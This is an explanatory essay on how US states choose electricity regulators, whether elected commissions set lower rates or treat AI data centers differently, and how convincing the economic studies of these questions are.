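# Elected and appointed electricity regulators and the location of AI data centers in the United States

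## How US states regulate electricity and choose their regulators

Most households in the United States buy electricity from a private company with a monopoly on delivering it to their area, and a state agency sets the rates that company may charge. The agency's name varies by state (Public Service Commission in Georgia, Corporation Commission in Arizona, Public Utilities Commission in South Dakota), and "commission" is the general word for all of them. Voters elect the commissioners in ten states, and governors or legislatures choose them in the other forty.

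In October 2025, MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state governments, still called the contests for electricity regulators' seats "obscure down-ballot elections". Data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) have brought them more attention, because a single site can draw tens or hundreds of megawatts and somebody has to pay for the power plants and lines that supply it.

People who think elected regulators matter for AI may have different claims in mind. One is that elections change what households pay for electricity, which economists have studied for decades with mixed results. Another is that elected commissions treat data centers differently than appointed ones do, and the evidence for this consists of individual cases. A third is that how a state chooses its regulators affects where companies build AI computing capacity, which hardly anyone has tested.

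### What a commission decides

Commissions regulate investor-owned utilities, the private electricity companies that each hold a service territory. These utilities serve about 63% of US electricity customers according to *Return on Equity Reform* (2025), by the energy research organization RMI, and almost three-quarters according to *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 2024). City-owned utilities, customer-owned cooperatives and public power districts serve the rest.

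The main proceeding is the rate case. A utility files for new rates, the commission's accountants review its costs, and the commission's economists work on how to divide those costs among customers. The parties submit testimony and cross-examine each other's witnesses, unless they settle first. A party that dislikes the outcome can ask the commission to reconsider and then go to court. RMI estimates that the process takes 12 to 18 months. Utilities can change some charges without a rate case, through riders, which are surcharges for one particular cost, or formula rates, which let a utility adjust its charges every year by an agreed rule.

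Commissions also rule on utilities' investment plans and, usually, on special contracts, in which a utility and one large customer negotiate their own terms. For example, the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026) reported that it had approved an agreement for 9,885 megawatts of new supply from Georgia Power, the state's big investor-owned utility. About 80% of that supply will serve new large customers such as data centers.

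### The revenue requirement

A rate case has to settle how much the utility may collect in a year and then who pays it. The yearly total is the revenue requirement. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a training manual from the national association of state utility commissioners, gives the standard formula:

Revenue requirement = (r × RB) + O&M + D + T

- RB is the rate base: the original cost of the plant and equipment now in service, minus the depreciation that customers have already paid.
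- r is the allowed rate of return, a percentage that covers interest to lenders and profit to shareholders.
- O&M is the cost of operating and maintaining the system, including administration.
- D is depreciation, the slice of the original cost that the utility recovers this year.
- T is taxes, including income tax.

The last three terms reimburse the utility for its costs. Profit comes from the first, so a utility that wants to earn more has to own more plant. RMI calls the resulting preference for construction over cheaper alternatives "capex bias" and argues that it has been expensive because commissions have long allowed shareholders higher returns than investors require. RMI estimates the excess at $5.9 billion a year over 30 years, within a range of $2.5 billion to $8.8 billion, and concedes that other researchers have produced lower estimates.

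Experts use financial models to estimate the return that investors require, because it cannot be observed directly. The parties' experts disagree, which is why the rate of return is among the most bitterly fought items in a rate case. The shareholders' part of it is the allowed return on equity, which averaged 9.84% for electric utilities in the first half of 2026, the same as in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Average gas ROE edges down as electric holds firm in H1 2026* (2026). RMI estimates that the return on equity alone makes up 15 to 20% of customers' bills. The allowed return is not guaranteed, and a utility earns less if its costs overrun or its sales fall short of expectations. A commission can also refuse to let a utility recover imprudent spending, or the cost of a plant that turned out not to be "used and useful".

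### Dividing the total among customers

Cost allocation divides the revenue requirement among rate classes, the groups of customers who pay on the same terms. In the process NARUC describes, analysts first sort costs by function (generation, transmission, distribution, billing), then by what drives them (customers' energy use over the year, their demand at the moments of highest load, or the number of customers). Finally, they assign the costs to the classes that cause them. Because the total is already fixed, reducing one class's share increases what other classes pay.

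Commissioners have real discretion in allocating costs. Analysts can defend several methods of measuring who causes a cost, and the methods give different answers. The Regulatory Assistance Project's *Electric Cost Allocation for a New Era* quotes a 2016 order in which Wisconsin's commission followed its usual practice of considering several cost studies and the effect on customers' bills, rather than relying on a single study. Some commissions also apply a rule of gradualism, under which no customer class may receive more than twice the rate increase of any other.

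### A worked example: a $1 billion plant for a data center

Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion power plant mainly because a 500-megawatt data center is coming. The figures that follow are invented, except that the return on equity matches the current average and the income tax rate is the federal 21%. Shareholders supply half the money at 9.8% and lenders supply half at 5%, which makes the allowed rate of return 7.4%. In the first year the plant adds to the revenue requirement:

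- $74 million in return ($49 million to shareholders, $25 million to lenders)
- $33 million in depreciation, over a 30-year life
- $23 million in taxes ($13 million on the shareholders' return, $10 million on property)
- $20 million in operation and maintenance, leaving fuel aside

That comes to $150 million. The cost falls a little in later years because depreciation shrinks the rate base. Suppose the utility's whole system, including the data center, peaks at 5,000 megawatts.

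| Customers | Peak demand | Share of peak | Plant cost spread by share of peak | Plant cost assigned to the data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 2,250 MW | 45% | $67.5 million | $0 |
| Commercial | 1,250 MW | 25% | $37.5 million | $0 |
| Other industrial | 1,000 MW | 20% | $30 million | $0 |
| Data center | 500 MW | 10% | $15 million | $150 million |

If the utility has a million residential customers, spreading the cost adds $67.50 to each customer's bills in the first year, or about $5.60 a month. The data center then pays a tenth of the cost of a plant that nobody would have built without it. Shareholders collect their $49 million whether or not the cost is spread, which is consistent with NARUC's remark that utilities generally care more about their total revenue than about how much of it each group of customers pays.

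Those numbers overstate what other customers lose, because under the same peak-share method the data center also takes on 10% of the cost of the old power plants. If the old plants cost $900 million a year, the other customers paid all of that before the data center arrived. Afterwards they pay 90% of $1,050 million, or $945 million, so their net loss is $45 million, not $135 million. If the old plants cost $1.35 billion a year, the other customers break even, and above that the data center lowers their bills. The new plant costs $300,000 a year per megawatt of data center demand, and the other customers lose whenever the old plants cost less than that per megawatt of their own demand.

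Assigning the whole cost to the data center avoids this problem only as long as the data center keeps paying. If it closes after five years, $833 million of the plant's cost is still in the rate base, and the commission must charge it to the remaining customers or make shareholders absorb it. One remedy is to have the customer pay for construction up front. NARUC calls this payment a contribution in aid of construction, and the plant it funds usually stays out of the rate base. In the example, that would leave about $30 million a year of running costs and property tax to collect. It would also eliminate the shareholders' $49 million, so a utility might prefer another arrangement. Large-load tariffs, which are published terms for very large customers, often address the same risk through minimum payments, long contracts and exit fees.

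Under Georgia's agreement, as the Georgia Public Service Commission describes it, rates are frozen through the end of 2028, and Georgia Power then provides a financial backstop for the new projects in 2029, 2030 and 2031. If the utility fails to sign enough data centers, the commission can still alter or reverse its approval. The commission concludes that the new customers will not raise current customers' rates, but this forecast depends on contracts that Georgia Power was still hoping to complete by the end of 2026.

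### Who chooses the commissioners

Ballotpedia's *Nine states are holding public utility commission elections this year* (2026) lists ten states where voters elect commissioners: Alabama, Arizona, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, North Dakota, Oklahoma and South Dakota. Governors appoint commissioners in 36 states, by MultiState's count. The legislature chooses them in Virginia and South Carolina, and the governor and the legislature each fill some of the seats in Tennessee and North Carolina.

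Most governors who appoint commissioners need the consent of the state senate or the whole legislature, and in six states candidates must first go through a nominating body, according to the *Research Note* of the Platte Institute, a Nebraska policy group. Ohio's nominating body includes the heads of the state bar association and the accountancy board. In Massachusetts, a cabinet secretary makes the appointment and the governor approves it. MultiState finds that 47 states have commissions of three to five members who serve four to six years.

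Some states elect utility commissioners by district and others elect them statewide. The Platte Institute, which counts eleven elected commissions where other sources count ten, finds five elected by district and six statewide. Montana switched from statewide to district elections in 1974, when its legislature replaced three commissioners serving six-year terms with five serving four-year terms, according to a Montana Legislature report. South Dakota and Georgia elect commissioners statewide, although Georgia's seats carry district numbers. Plaintiffs challenged Georgia's statewide elections under voting rights law, and the case postponed two elections due in 2022. Floodlight's *Voting rights decision may curb push to diversify Georgia, Alabama utility commissions* reports that an appeals court ended hopes of new maps. Georgia's legislature then passed a bill that let the two members whose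 elections were postponed stay until an election in 2025 and extended three other members' terms from six years to eight, according to S&P Global.

Some members of elected commissions first took office by appointment. In Alabama, the governor fills vacant seats, and the appointees later run as incumbents. Every Alabama commissioner serving in early 2026 had first taken office this way, according to the findings in the Alabama Legislature's *Reported Substitute for HB392* (2026). The bill would abolish the elections, and its sponsors meant this finding as an argument for appointment. Lauren McDonald, now vice chairman of Georgia's commission, was also first appointed by a governor, in 1998.

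That Alabama bill failed, but a more complicated one passed. The Alabama Legislature's *HB475* (2026) began as a proposal for regular rate hearings, and the state senate rewrote it a day before the governor signed it, as States Newsroom's *Gov. Kay Ivey signs bill giving governor more control over PSC* (2026) reports. Under the new law:

- the commission grows from three members to seven on January 18, 2027, and the governor picks the four new ones from lists that legislative leaders of both parties supply;
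- elections by congressional district, for six-year terms, replace statewide elections for four-year terms in stages, ending in January 2033;
- a Secretary of Energy, who serves at the governor's pleasure, directs the commission's work and sets its agendas, which only a vote of five members can amend.

Governor Kay Ivey has named the four. She had already filled the commission president's seat in June 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Alabama Public Service Commission election, 2026*, so five of the seven members in January 2027 should be her appointees. For at least the next two years, Alabama's commission will hardly be an elected body. *Voters in 9 states will pick the people overseeing their power bills* (Krawczyk, 2026) reports that a Democratic candidate for the commission sued to undo the expansion.

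States can switch between electing and appointing their regulators. New Mexico's voters elected a five-member commission by district until a 2020 constitutional amendment replaced it with three members whom the governor appoints from a nominating committee's list. *Senate 550*, a proposal in the West Virginia Legislature, would replace appointment with statewide nonpartisan elections.

Nebraska is one of the ten states with elected utility commissions, but its Public Service Commission regulates natural gas utilities and does not set electric rates. Nebraska is the only state where customer-owned utilities provide all retail electricity, according to the Nebraska Power Review Board, the state agency that oversees them. The board has no authority to investigate electric rates or hold hearings on them. Customers take complaints about rates to the elected board of their local power district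 or to the city council, so Nebraskans still vote for the people who set their electric rates. Any comparison of elected and appointed commissions on electricity therefore has nine elected states, not ten.

### What commissions do not decide

The Georgia Public Service Commission states that it "does not approve data center construction, location or operation". It regulates Georgia Power as a supplier, while counties and cities handle zoning and building permits. Residents do not always see this division. When Commissioner Peter Hubbard, who won his seat in 2025, held town hall meetings on data centers, people asked him when and where the buildings would go up and worried about noise. He said his office instead let him draw attention to places where costs might shift onto households.

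State commissions do not regulate every seller of electricity. Georgia Power is the only electric provider that Georgia's commission regulates, so a data center that buys from a cooperative or a city utility is largely outside the commission's control. In states that let customers choose their electricity supplier, the utility handles only distribution, billing and customer service, and the commission no longer sets the price of generation through the formula above. Federal regulators oversee interstate transmission and wholesale power sales.

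Commissions also have only the powers that state law gives them, and legislatures can take those powers back. Alabama's new law forbids any increase in base electric rates before January 2029, whoever sits on the commission. Legislatures also set tax breaks. Hubbard has criticized Georgia's tax incentives for data centers, but as a commissioner he had no vote on the several bills to curb them that failed in the 2026 session.

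## Why the method of choosing regulators might matter

The simplest theory predicts no difference between elected and appointed regulators. Governors face voters too, so a governor who appoints commissioners has as much reason to give households cheap power as a commissioner who runs for the seat. Under either method, policy should match what the median voter wants (the voter with half the electorate on each side). Besley (2002), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, notes that the economists David Baron and Jean-Jacques Laffont modeled regulation this way. On this view, elected and appointed commissions differ only if different people vote in the two kinds of election.

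The method of choosing regulators is likely to make a bigger difference only if elections for governor convey voters' wishes about electricity poorly. Besley and Coate (2003) suggest in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* that they do, because people have a single vote for governor and most base it on other issues.

### Besley and Coate's model

In the model, a state must set its level of public spending and the regulated price of electricity. Most citizens are consumers, who want the price low. A minority are stakeholders, such as shareholders, who gain more from the utility's profits than they lose on their own bills. Two parties disagree about spending, and each wants to win so that it can carry out its own policy. Some voters are rational and choose the candidate who would leave them better off. The rest are noise voters, who respond to things like a candidate's charm. Nobody can predict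 how the noise voters will split, so the party with more rational votes usually wins, but not always.

In the model, if voters elect the regulator, price is the only issue in that race. Rational consumers back the pro-consumer candidate and stakeholders back the other one. Consumers outnumber stakeholders, so both parties run pro-consumer candidates (Proposition 1).

If the governor appoints the regulator, a vote for governor is a vote on both the price and spending. Consumers care a little about the price but much more about spending, so they stay with their party whichever regulator it would appoint. Stakeholders care enough about the price to switch parties over it. A party can therefore win stakeholders' votes by choosing a pro-stakeholder regulator and lose hardly any consumers' votes, so both parties choose one (Proposition 2).

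An example with invented numbers shows how strong this pull can be. An electorate has 90 rational consumers, 10 stakeholders and 25 noise voters. Half of the consumers and half of the stakeholders prefer each party's spending policy, and each of them values getting the preferred policy at $300 a year. A pro-stakeholder regulator costs each consumer $50 a year and gives each stakeholder $400. If only one party offers such a regulator, it gets the votes of 45 consumers and all 10 stakeholders, while its rival gets 45 consumers. If any split of the noise voters is equally likely, the party offering the regulator wins 70% of the time. Most members of both parties are consumers, and the table gives a party's chance of winning and the average value of the outcome to one of its consumer members.

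| | Rival offers a pro-consumer regulator | Rival offers a pro-stakeholder regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Party offers a pro-consumer regulator | 50%, $150 | 30%, $55 |
| Party offers a pro-stakeholder regulator | 70%, $175 | 50%, $100 |

A party does better by choosing a pro-stakeholder regulator, whatever its rival does. If both parties choose one, neither gains votes, and their consumer members end up with $100 instead of $150. In a separate election for regulator, the pro-stakeholder candidate would have 10 rational votes against 90 and would lose even if every noise voter supported that candidate.

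Campaign money gives parties more reason to offer pro-stakeholder regulators under appointment. If the stakeholders organize and can pay for advertising that sways noise voters, a party that offers a pro-consumer regulator risks having them fund its rival. Once both parties offer pro-stakeholder regulators, the stakeholders have no reason to fund either. The threat of funding can therefore influence the choice of regulator even if the stakeholders spend nothing, and a researcher who looked only at contributions to governors could miss it.

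### What the result depends on

The argument depends mostly on electricity mattering little to consumers when they vote for governor. If they chose their governor based on power bills, a party would lose more votes than it gained by siding with the utility. The parties must also differ on spending, because otherwise voters could only choose between them based on the regulators they would appoint.

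Besley and Coate's result also depends on the parties' motives, and is more secure where parties have convictions and stick to them. A party that cares only about winning doesn't mind a high electricity price, so if its position on spending is fixed, it sides with stakeholders even more readily. But such a party would also want to move toward the median voter on spending. If both parties took the median position, electricity would decide the election and consumers would get the policy they want, as in the simplest theory. Even that outcome may not be stable, because a party could then shift slightly on spending, keep the votes of nearly half the consumers and gain those of all the stakeholders.

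Proposition 1 also depends on voters knowing which candidate for regulator is pro-stakeholder. These races are usually obscure, so they have more noise voters. If the example had 200 noise voters instead of 25, a pro-stakeholder candidate who won more than 140 of them would beat the consumers' favorite. The utility industry also puts money into these races. Floodlight's *Utility regulators take millions from industries they oversee. What could go wrong?* examined contributions of $250 or more to 54 elected commissioners in nine states over the ten years to 2023. More than a third of the money, over $13.5 million, came from fossil fuel and electric utility interests, and in Alabama the share was almost 55%. These figures don't show that the money changed any result, but they are a reason not to assume that elected regulators are free of obligations to the industry.

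### From a regulator's leaning to a price

A regulator's leaning can be written as a number. Suppose the regulator maximizes consumer surplus (what electricity is worth to customers beyond what they pay for it) plus λ times the utility's profit. The best price is then:

p = c / (1 − (1 − 1/λ)/ε)

- p is the price per kilowatt-hour.
- c is the cost of supplying one more kilowatt-hour.
- λ is how much the regulator values a dollar of profit compared with a dollar in consumers' pockets.
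- ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%.

At λ = 1 the regulator is neutral and the price equals c. A higher λ adds a markup, which is larger when demand responds less to price. *Accountability in Government and Regulatory Policies* (Guerriero 2009) cites 0.81 as the median of earlier estimates of long-run ε for households. With that figure and a cost of 10 cents, a regulator with λ = 1.1 sets a price of 11.3 cents, and one with λ = 1.25 sets 13.3 cents.

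If more expensive fuel raises the cost to 12 cents, the first regulator's price goes up by 2.3 cents and the second's by 2.7 cents, because each markup is a percentage of cost. A regulator who puts less weight on profit therefore raises the price less when costs rise. If elections produce such regulators, elected commissions should have lower rates and pass through less of a cost increase. Economists have tested both predictions.

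The formula's ranking of the two regulators applies to actual rate cases, but the formula shouldn't be taken literally. It implies that customers pay more than the full amount of a cost increase, whereas a rate case in principle reimburses costs dollar for dollar. In practice, a commission's leaning affects the return it allows, the spending it refuses to let the utility recover and how long it takes to decide.

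### Guerriero's alternative: elected officials work harder

Guerriero also expects elected regulators to lower prices, but by working harder to uncover a utility's true costs, which the utility knows and the commission doesn't. If power costs 8 cents and the utility convinces the commission that it costs 10, the utility keeps the 2-cent difference. If hearings uncover the true cost 40% of the time, the expected overcharge is 1.2 cents. It falls to 0.8 cents if a harder-working regulator uncovers the true cost 60% of the time.

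In the model, an elected regulator works to keep the job, which requires doing better than voters would expect of an average challenger, while an appointed regulator works to build a reputation for talent. The benefit of a little more effort is ᾱ/e for the appointed regulator, where ᾱ is average talent and e is the effort already made. For the elected regulator it is f(ᾱ) × ᾱ/e, where f(ᾱ) measures how tightly regulators' talents cluster around the average. If their talents are much alike, f(ᾱ) is greater than 1, and the elected regulator works harder because a small improvement in performance makes a big difference to the chance of re-election.

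Guerriero objects that Besley and Coate's result fails if a utility can bribe regulators after they take office. In his own model, officials refuse bribes if they value the job enough. His account also covers the judges who hear appeals of commission decisions. Judges rule on many subjects, so electing them doesn't separate electricity from other issues. Besley and Coate's argument therefore gives no reason to expect elected judges to favor consumers.

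Guerriero assumes that the news media follow rate hearings closely and that officials' performance there affects whether they keep their posts. This is doubtful for elected regulators, because voters would have to notice their work and most commission races get little attention.

### The hold-up problem

Both theories so far suggest that elections are good for customers. But a utility has to spend a great deal of money on a power plant before it can charge anyone for the electricity, and it can't undo that investment. Once the plant is built, a commission can hold rates down and customers will still get the power. A utility that expects this won't build the plant. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

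*Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process* (Blackman and Zeckhauser, 1992) gives an example in which a plant costs 700 to build, each unit of power then costs 10 to produce, and customers buy 100 − p units at price p. A price of 18.6 just covers all the costs and leaves customers with a surplus of 3,313. Once the utility has built the plant, the regulator can raise customers' surplus to 4,050 by cutting the price to 10, but the utility then loses the 700 it spent on construction. The utility foresees the cut and doesn't build, so customers get no surplus. They would be better off with a regulator who let the utility charge the monopoly price of 55, which would leave them a surplus of about 1,010.

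Blackman and Zeckhauser give the regulator the same weighted objective as in the pricing rule above. For their plant, a weight on profit of about 1.12 is just enough for the utility to recover its costs. The utility won't build the plant under a neutral regulator who can't make binding promises, so voters in this example gain from choosing someone slightly biased toward the utility.

The economic historian Werner Troesken, cited by Besley, found that state commissions made it easier for cities to attract private gas companies, because the companies thought state regulators were more sympathetic than local ones. Electing state commissioners brings back some of the local pressure. Blackman and Zeckhauser also argue that customers protest against large rate increases even when costs justify them, but seldom complain if rates stay flat while costs fall. Regulators who give in to this pressure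 hold rates down when costs are high, as they are during a building boom for data centers, and let utilities make up the loss when costs are low.

Hold-up can also occur under appointed commissions, because it depends on how much regulators care about low prices today. In *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation*, Lim and Yurukoglu (2018) model hold-up in electricity distribution and distinguish regulators by political ideology, not by whether they were elected or appointed.

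The danger may still be modest. Courts and statutes entitle utilities to an opportunity to earn a fair return on prudent spending. RMI's estimate that allowed returns are higher than investors require suggests that many commissions could be stricter without stopping investment. Blackman and Zeckhauser also argue that growing demand protects utilities, because a commission that cheats investors now will make it hard to finance the next plant, but that this protection fails if investors can predict which plant will be the last. Data centers should therefore make regulators' promises more credible while the boom lasts, though the effect will be weaker if investors expect it to end.

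### What the theories imply for data centers

If elected commissions keep all rates low, that should attract data centers, but probably only weakly. The research group Epoch AI models a one-gigawatt AI data center that costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year to own and run. Electricity accounts for about $0.59 million of that, or 7%, at Epoch AI's assumed price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 10% discount on electricity would cut the total by 0.7%.

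If a company has already bought its servers and they sit idle for lack of power, a one-month delay costs about as much as a 10% discount on electricity would save in eleven years. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports waits of more than five years for a grid connection in some regions. It compares grid power with several off-grid designs across the continental United States and includes the computing a company loses while it waits. Off-grid solar panels and batteries wired for direct current were rarely the cheapest source per kilowatt-hour, but they had the lowest cost in 85% of locations when lost computing was included. The share was 55% if gas plants could start sooner than the paper's main case assumed.

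If elected commissions discourage utilities from building, they could drive data centers away even if their states have the lowest rates in the country. But commissions control only part of the delay in getting power. Newkirk and colleagues also describe waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines and multi-year backlogs for transformers, which affect every state. A slow utility may change how a data center gets its power more than where the company builds it, since the company can supply its own power and stay in the state.

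Cost allocation gives a third prediction. Besley and Coate's model has one price for everybody, while a real commission sets a price for each rate class. The model also leaves out the data center, a customer that wants low rates but has no vote. Like the stakeholders, the data center's owner has a lot at stake and money to spend on politics. The owner agrees with the utility that more plants should be built quickly, but disagrees with the utility and with households about who should pay for them.

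A pro-consumer commissioner can lower household bills by reducing shareholders' returns or by charging data centers more. Charging data centers more loses hardly any votes, and it doesn't worry the utility's investors because the utility still collects its full revenue requirement. Elected commissions should therefore be especially likely to favor strict large-load tariffs. A governor might be slower to support them, because governors also answer for jobs and tax revenue.

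A commission has less room to do this before a data center is built, because the developer can still choose another state. Once built, the data center is as immovable as a power plant, and because power is a small part of its costs, a rate increase won't make it use much less. The data center then has a hold-up problem of its own. A developer who anticipates this should want a long contract with fixed terms, and the utility and its other customers want one too, in case the data center closes early. If large-load tariffs also reassure utilities that someone will pay for new plants, a strict commission could get data centers connected sooner.

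These effects work in different directions, and theory alone doesn't show which is largest. Theory predicts fairly clearly that elected commissions will put more of the cost on data centers, but it doesn't clearly predict how the method of choosing regulators affects where data centers are built.

### When power bills matter in elections for governor

Besley and Coate's argument for a gap between elected and appointed regulators assumes that voters don't choose their governor based on electricity issues, which has become less true. In an October 2025 Associated Press-NORC poll reported by Fortune (2025), 36% of US adults called electricity bills a major source of stress. Axios' *Trump's focus on cultural issues amid high energy bills zaps Republicans* (2025) reports that Mikie Sherrill won the New Jersey governorship on a promise to freeze utility rates.

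Such pressure can work before any consumer switches parties. Suppose the pro-stakeholder regulator in the invented example above cost each consumer more than $200 a year instead of $50. Each party would then do better with a pro-consumer regulator whatever its rival did, although no consumer would switch parties until the pro-stakeholder regulator cost them more than $300 a year. Appointed commissions should then start to behave like elected ones.

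Indiana, where the governor appoints the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission, looks like a case of this. Governor Mike Braun named three of the commission's five members in December 2025 as part of a pledge to tackle "excessive" rate increases (Tomich, 2025, *Indiana governor overhauls utility regulatory panel*). He named a fourth in July 2026. That month the commission announced an investigation of utilities' return on equity, one of 16 measures in its *Energy Affordability Report* (2026).

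The gap between elected and appointed regulators could persist for two reasons. First, the public attention that makes governors careful about power bills also reaches commission races, where better-informed voters could push elected commissioners to favor consumers even more. Second, if Guerriero is right that elected regulators simply work harder, a governor's worries about power bills won't close the gap unless appointed regulators come to believe their careers depend on finding out what electricity really costs.

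## Statistical studies of electricity rates and utility profits

Economists have compared elected and appointed commissions since the late 1970s, and the early studies found little difference between them. Kenneth Costello reviewed this work in 1984 and concluded that the method of selection "probably makes little difference to the average ratepayer" (quoted in Besley). Primeaux and Mann's *Regulator Selection Methods and Electricity Prices* (1986) also found no statistically significant difference in rates, according to Quast's *Do Elected Public Utility Commissioners Behave More Politically than Appointed Ones?* (2006).

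Besley cites three early researchers. Peter Navarro, who looked at how investors viewed each state instead of at rates, found in 1982 that commercial rating services considered states with elected regulators less favorable to utilities, which suggests stricter regulation. But in a 1985 study by Seth Norton, the only states with elected regulators fell into his "weakly regulated" group. William Gormley had noticed in 1981 that consumer groups were much more active where commissioners were appointed. If such groups push appointed commissions toward lower rates, a simple comparison of states will understate the effect of elections.

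These studies mostly compared states within a given year, which is a weak test. Of the nine states where voters now elect the commission that sets electric rates, all except Arizona lie in the Deep South or at least partly on the Great Plains. Comparing states in a single year can't separate the effect of elections from the effects of other things those states share, such as cheap coal or low wages.

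### Besley and Coate's estimate

Besley and Coate, whose model predicts lower rates under elected commissions, tested it on data from 1960 to 1997. They used about 40 states that kept the same method of selection throughout. In outline, the first step explains each state's average price in each year:

p = α + β + γx + e

- p is the average price per kilowatt-hour in one state and year.
- α is the state effect, the part of a state's price that stays above or below other states' prices year after year.
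- β is the year effect, which captures whatever moved prices everywhere, such as inflation.
- x stands for the state's fuel costs and its economic and demographic characteristics, and γ for their influence on price.
- e is whatever remains unexplained.

In the second step, Besley and Coate tested whether the state effects are lower in states where voters elect the commission, by regressing the effects on a variable that equals 1 for those states and 0 for the others. They ran both steps separately for residential, commercial and industrial customers.

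Households in states that elect their regulators paid an estimated $60 a year less, at 1992 prices (roughly $140 today). For a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, $60 is 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Only the residential gap was significant at the 5% level, so the commercial and industrial gaps could more easily be due to chance.

Their other test measured pass-through, the share of a change in costs that reaches rates. They built an index of each state's fuel costs by multiplying the prices of coal, gas and oil by each fuel's share of the state's power. States with appointed regulators passed about six times as much of a change in this index on to households as states with elected regulators did, and about twice as much on to commercial and industrial customers.

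The second test follows costs over time, so it would not be biased if states that elect their regulators had permanently cheap power. Besley took the two results together as good evidence that elected regulators favor consumers, and as grounds for rejecting Costello's conclusion.

The pass-through ratio for households is suspiciously large, though. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) notes that commissions began to adopt automatic fuel clauses in the 1960s and 1970s. These clauses adjust rates by formula when fuel costs change, without a new rate case, so commissioners have little opportunity to hold back the increase. The index may also misstate what some utilities paid because, as Guerriero describes it, it varies between states only through their mix of fuels. A power plant in North Dakota that burns coal from the mine next door doesn't necessarily pay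 more when the national coal price goes up. If it doesn't, its customers' steady rates would appear to result from having an elected commission.

### Why the comparison is hard to trust

The $60 estimate effectively rests on about 40 data points, one per state, no matter how many years of data each state has. Only about ten of those states elected their commissioners. Fuel costs, income and population can explain some of the other differences between states that elect commissioners and states that appoint them, but any omitted factor that makes power permanently cheaper in electing states such as Alabama or Oklahoma would be counted as an effect of elections.

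Nebraska is one of those ten states, but its customer-owned utilities have no shareholders to pay, so its low electricity rates are poor evidence of how elected commissions affect rates. Guerriero excludes Nebraska.

States that switched between electing and appointing regulators offer a better comparison in principle, because a researcher can measure each one against its own past. Besley counts only six such states between 1960 and 1997. When Besley and Coate added the switching states, the coefficient on election turned positive, which means higher prices under elected commissions.

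A fall in rates after a state stops electing its regulators isn't good evidence that elections raise rates. Texas stopped electing its regulators in 1976, Florida followed around 1980, and Minnesota switched back and forth during the 1970s, all while fuel prices were rising sharply. If a state abandons elections because its rates have jumped by more than its neighbors' rates, and the jump then fades, the new appointed commission will get credit for a fall that would have happened anyway.

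Researchers also have to decide how to classify commissions chosen by legislatures. Guerriero classifies Virginia's commissioners as appointed, which fits Besley and Coate's argument because people vote for legislators on many issues at once. But he records South Carolina as switching in 1996 from selection by the legislature to election by voters, while Quast reports that the legislature was still choosing the state's commissioners ten years later. The mistake is easy to make because legislators "elect" the commissioners.

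Besley and Coate probably made the same mistake. Besley counts fourteen electing states in 1960 and eleven in 1997, and Guerriero's list gives exactly those totals if Nebraska is added and South Carolina is wrongly counted as having switched. The mistake would not affect the $60 estimate, which excludes switching states, but one of the six cases in the test that includes them would be false. In Guerriero's data, the error can affect at most a few of South Carolina's 28 years, judging by the share of observations that he classes as elected (22%).

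Besley and Coate also looked for signs that low rates discourage investment, and found more power interruptions in electing states between 1984 and 1997. Besley calls this evidence "suggestive". It is weak because weather also causes interruptions, and four of the electing states (Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and Mississippi) are exposed to hurricanes.

### Guerriero's attempt to correct for states' choices

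Guerriero tried to account for the possibility that states with cheap power are also more likely to elect their regulators. He first examined which states elected their commissioners, using data on 49 states from 1970 to 1997. States with more hydroelectric power, which is cheap to generate, were more likely to do so. States where Republicans controlled both legislative houses were about three percentage points less likely to. States whose neighbors elected their regulators were much more likely to elect their own.

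He then used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect a state's chance of electing regulators but have no other connection with its rates. His instruments were Republican control of the legislature, the share of neighboring states that elect regulators and the share that elect their high-court judges. He also estimated the effect of electing judges, because his theory covers them too. The table gives his estimates of how much lower rates are under elected commissions, with percentages calculated from the average prices in his data.

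| Customers | Average price per kWh | Gap in a simple regression | Gap using instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 5.9 cents | 0.85 cents (14%) | 1.55 cents (26%) |
| Commercial | 5.5 cents | 0.71 cents (13%) | 1.76 cents (32%) |
| Industrial | 3.8 cents | 0.49 cents (13%) | 0.85 cents (22%) |

The estimates in the last column are implausibly large. By RMI's estimate, even a commission that allowed shareholders no return would reduce bills by at most about 20%. Guerriero's theory of harder-working regulators could explain the gap only if appointed commissions had overlooked inflated costs on an enormous scale for nearly three decades.

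A more likely explanation is that the instruments are flawed. Neighboring states often share fuel supplies, climate and wage levels, so a state surrounded by states that elect their regulators may have cheap power for reasons unrelated to its own commission. Guerriero's statistical checks don't reject the instruments, but such checks compare the instruments with one another and can miss a flaw that several of them share.

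The reported precision is doubtful too. In the simple regression for households, the estimate is eight times its standard error (a measure of how far chance alone might move it), and a ratio above about two normally counts as significant. Yet the regression explains only about 6% of the variation in the state effects. A regression with 49 observations could hardly produce both figures. They would be consistent if the regression included each state's effect 28 times, once for every year, and treated the copies as independent evidence. Correcting for that would make the standard error about five times larger, so the estimate would be only about one and a half times its standard error.

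Guerriero's results also changed between versions. The abstract of the 2006 version, *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies*, reports that electing judges significantly lowers rates but electing regulators doesn't, after accounting for the fact that states choose their own selection methods. In the 2009 version, he summarizes the reductions as about 30% from electing regulators and nearly 10% from electing judges. Both versions use US electricity data and treat the selection method as something to be explained. The estimated effect of electing regulators depends on the details of the analysis, so it isn't reliable.

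His inclusion of judges raises a problem for Besley and Coate. By his list, six of the nine states that always elected their regulators also always elected their high-court judges, compared with 13 of the 35 that always appointed regulators. A study that ignores the courts may therefore attribute the effects of judges' decisions to commissions.

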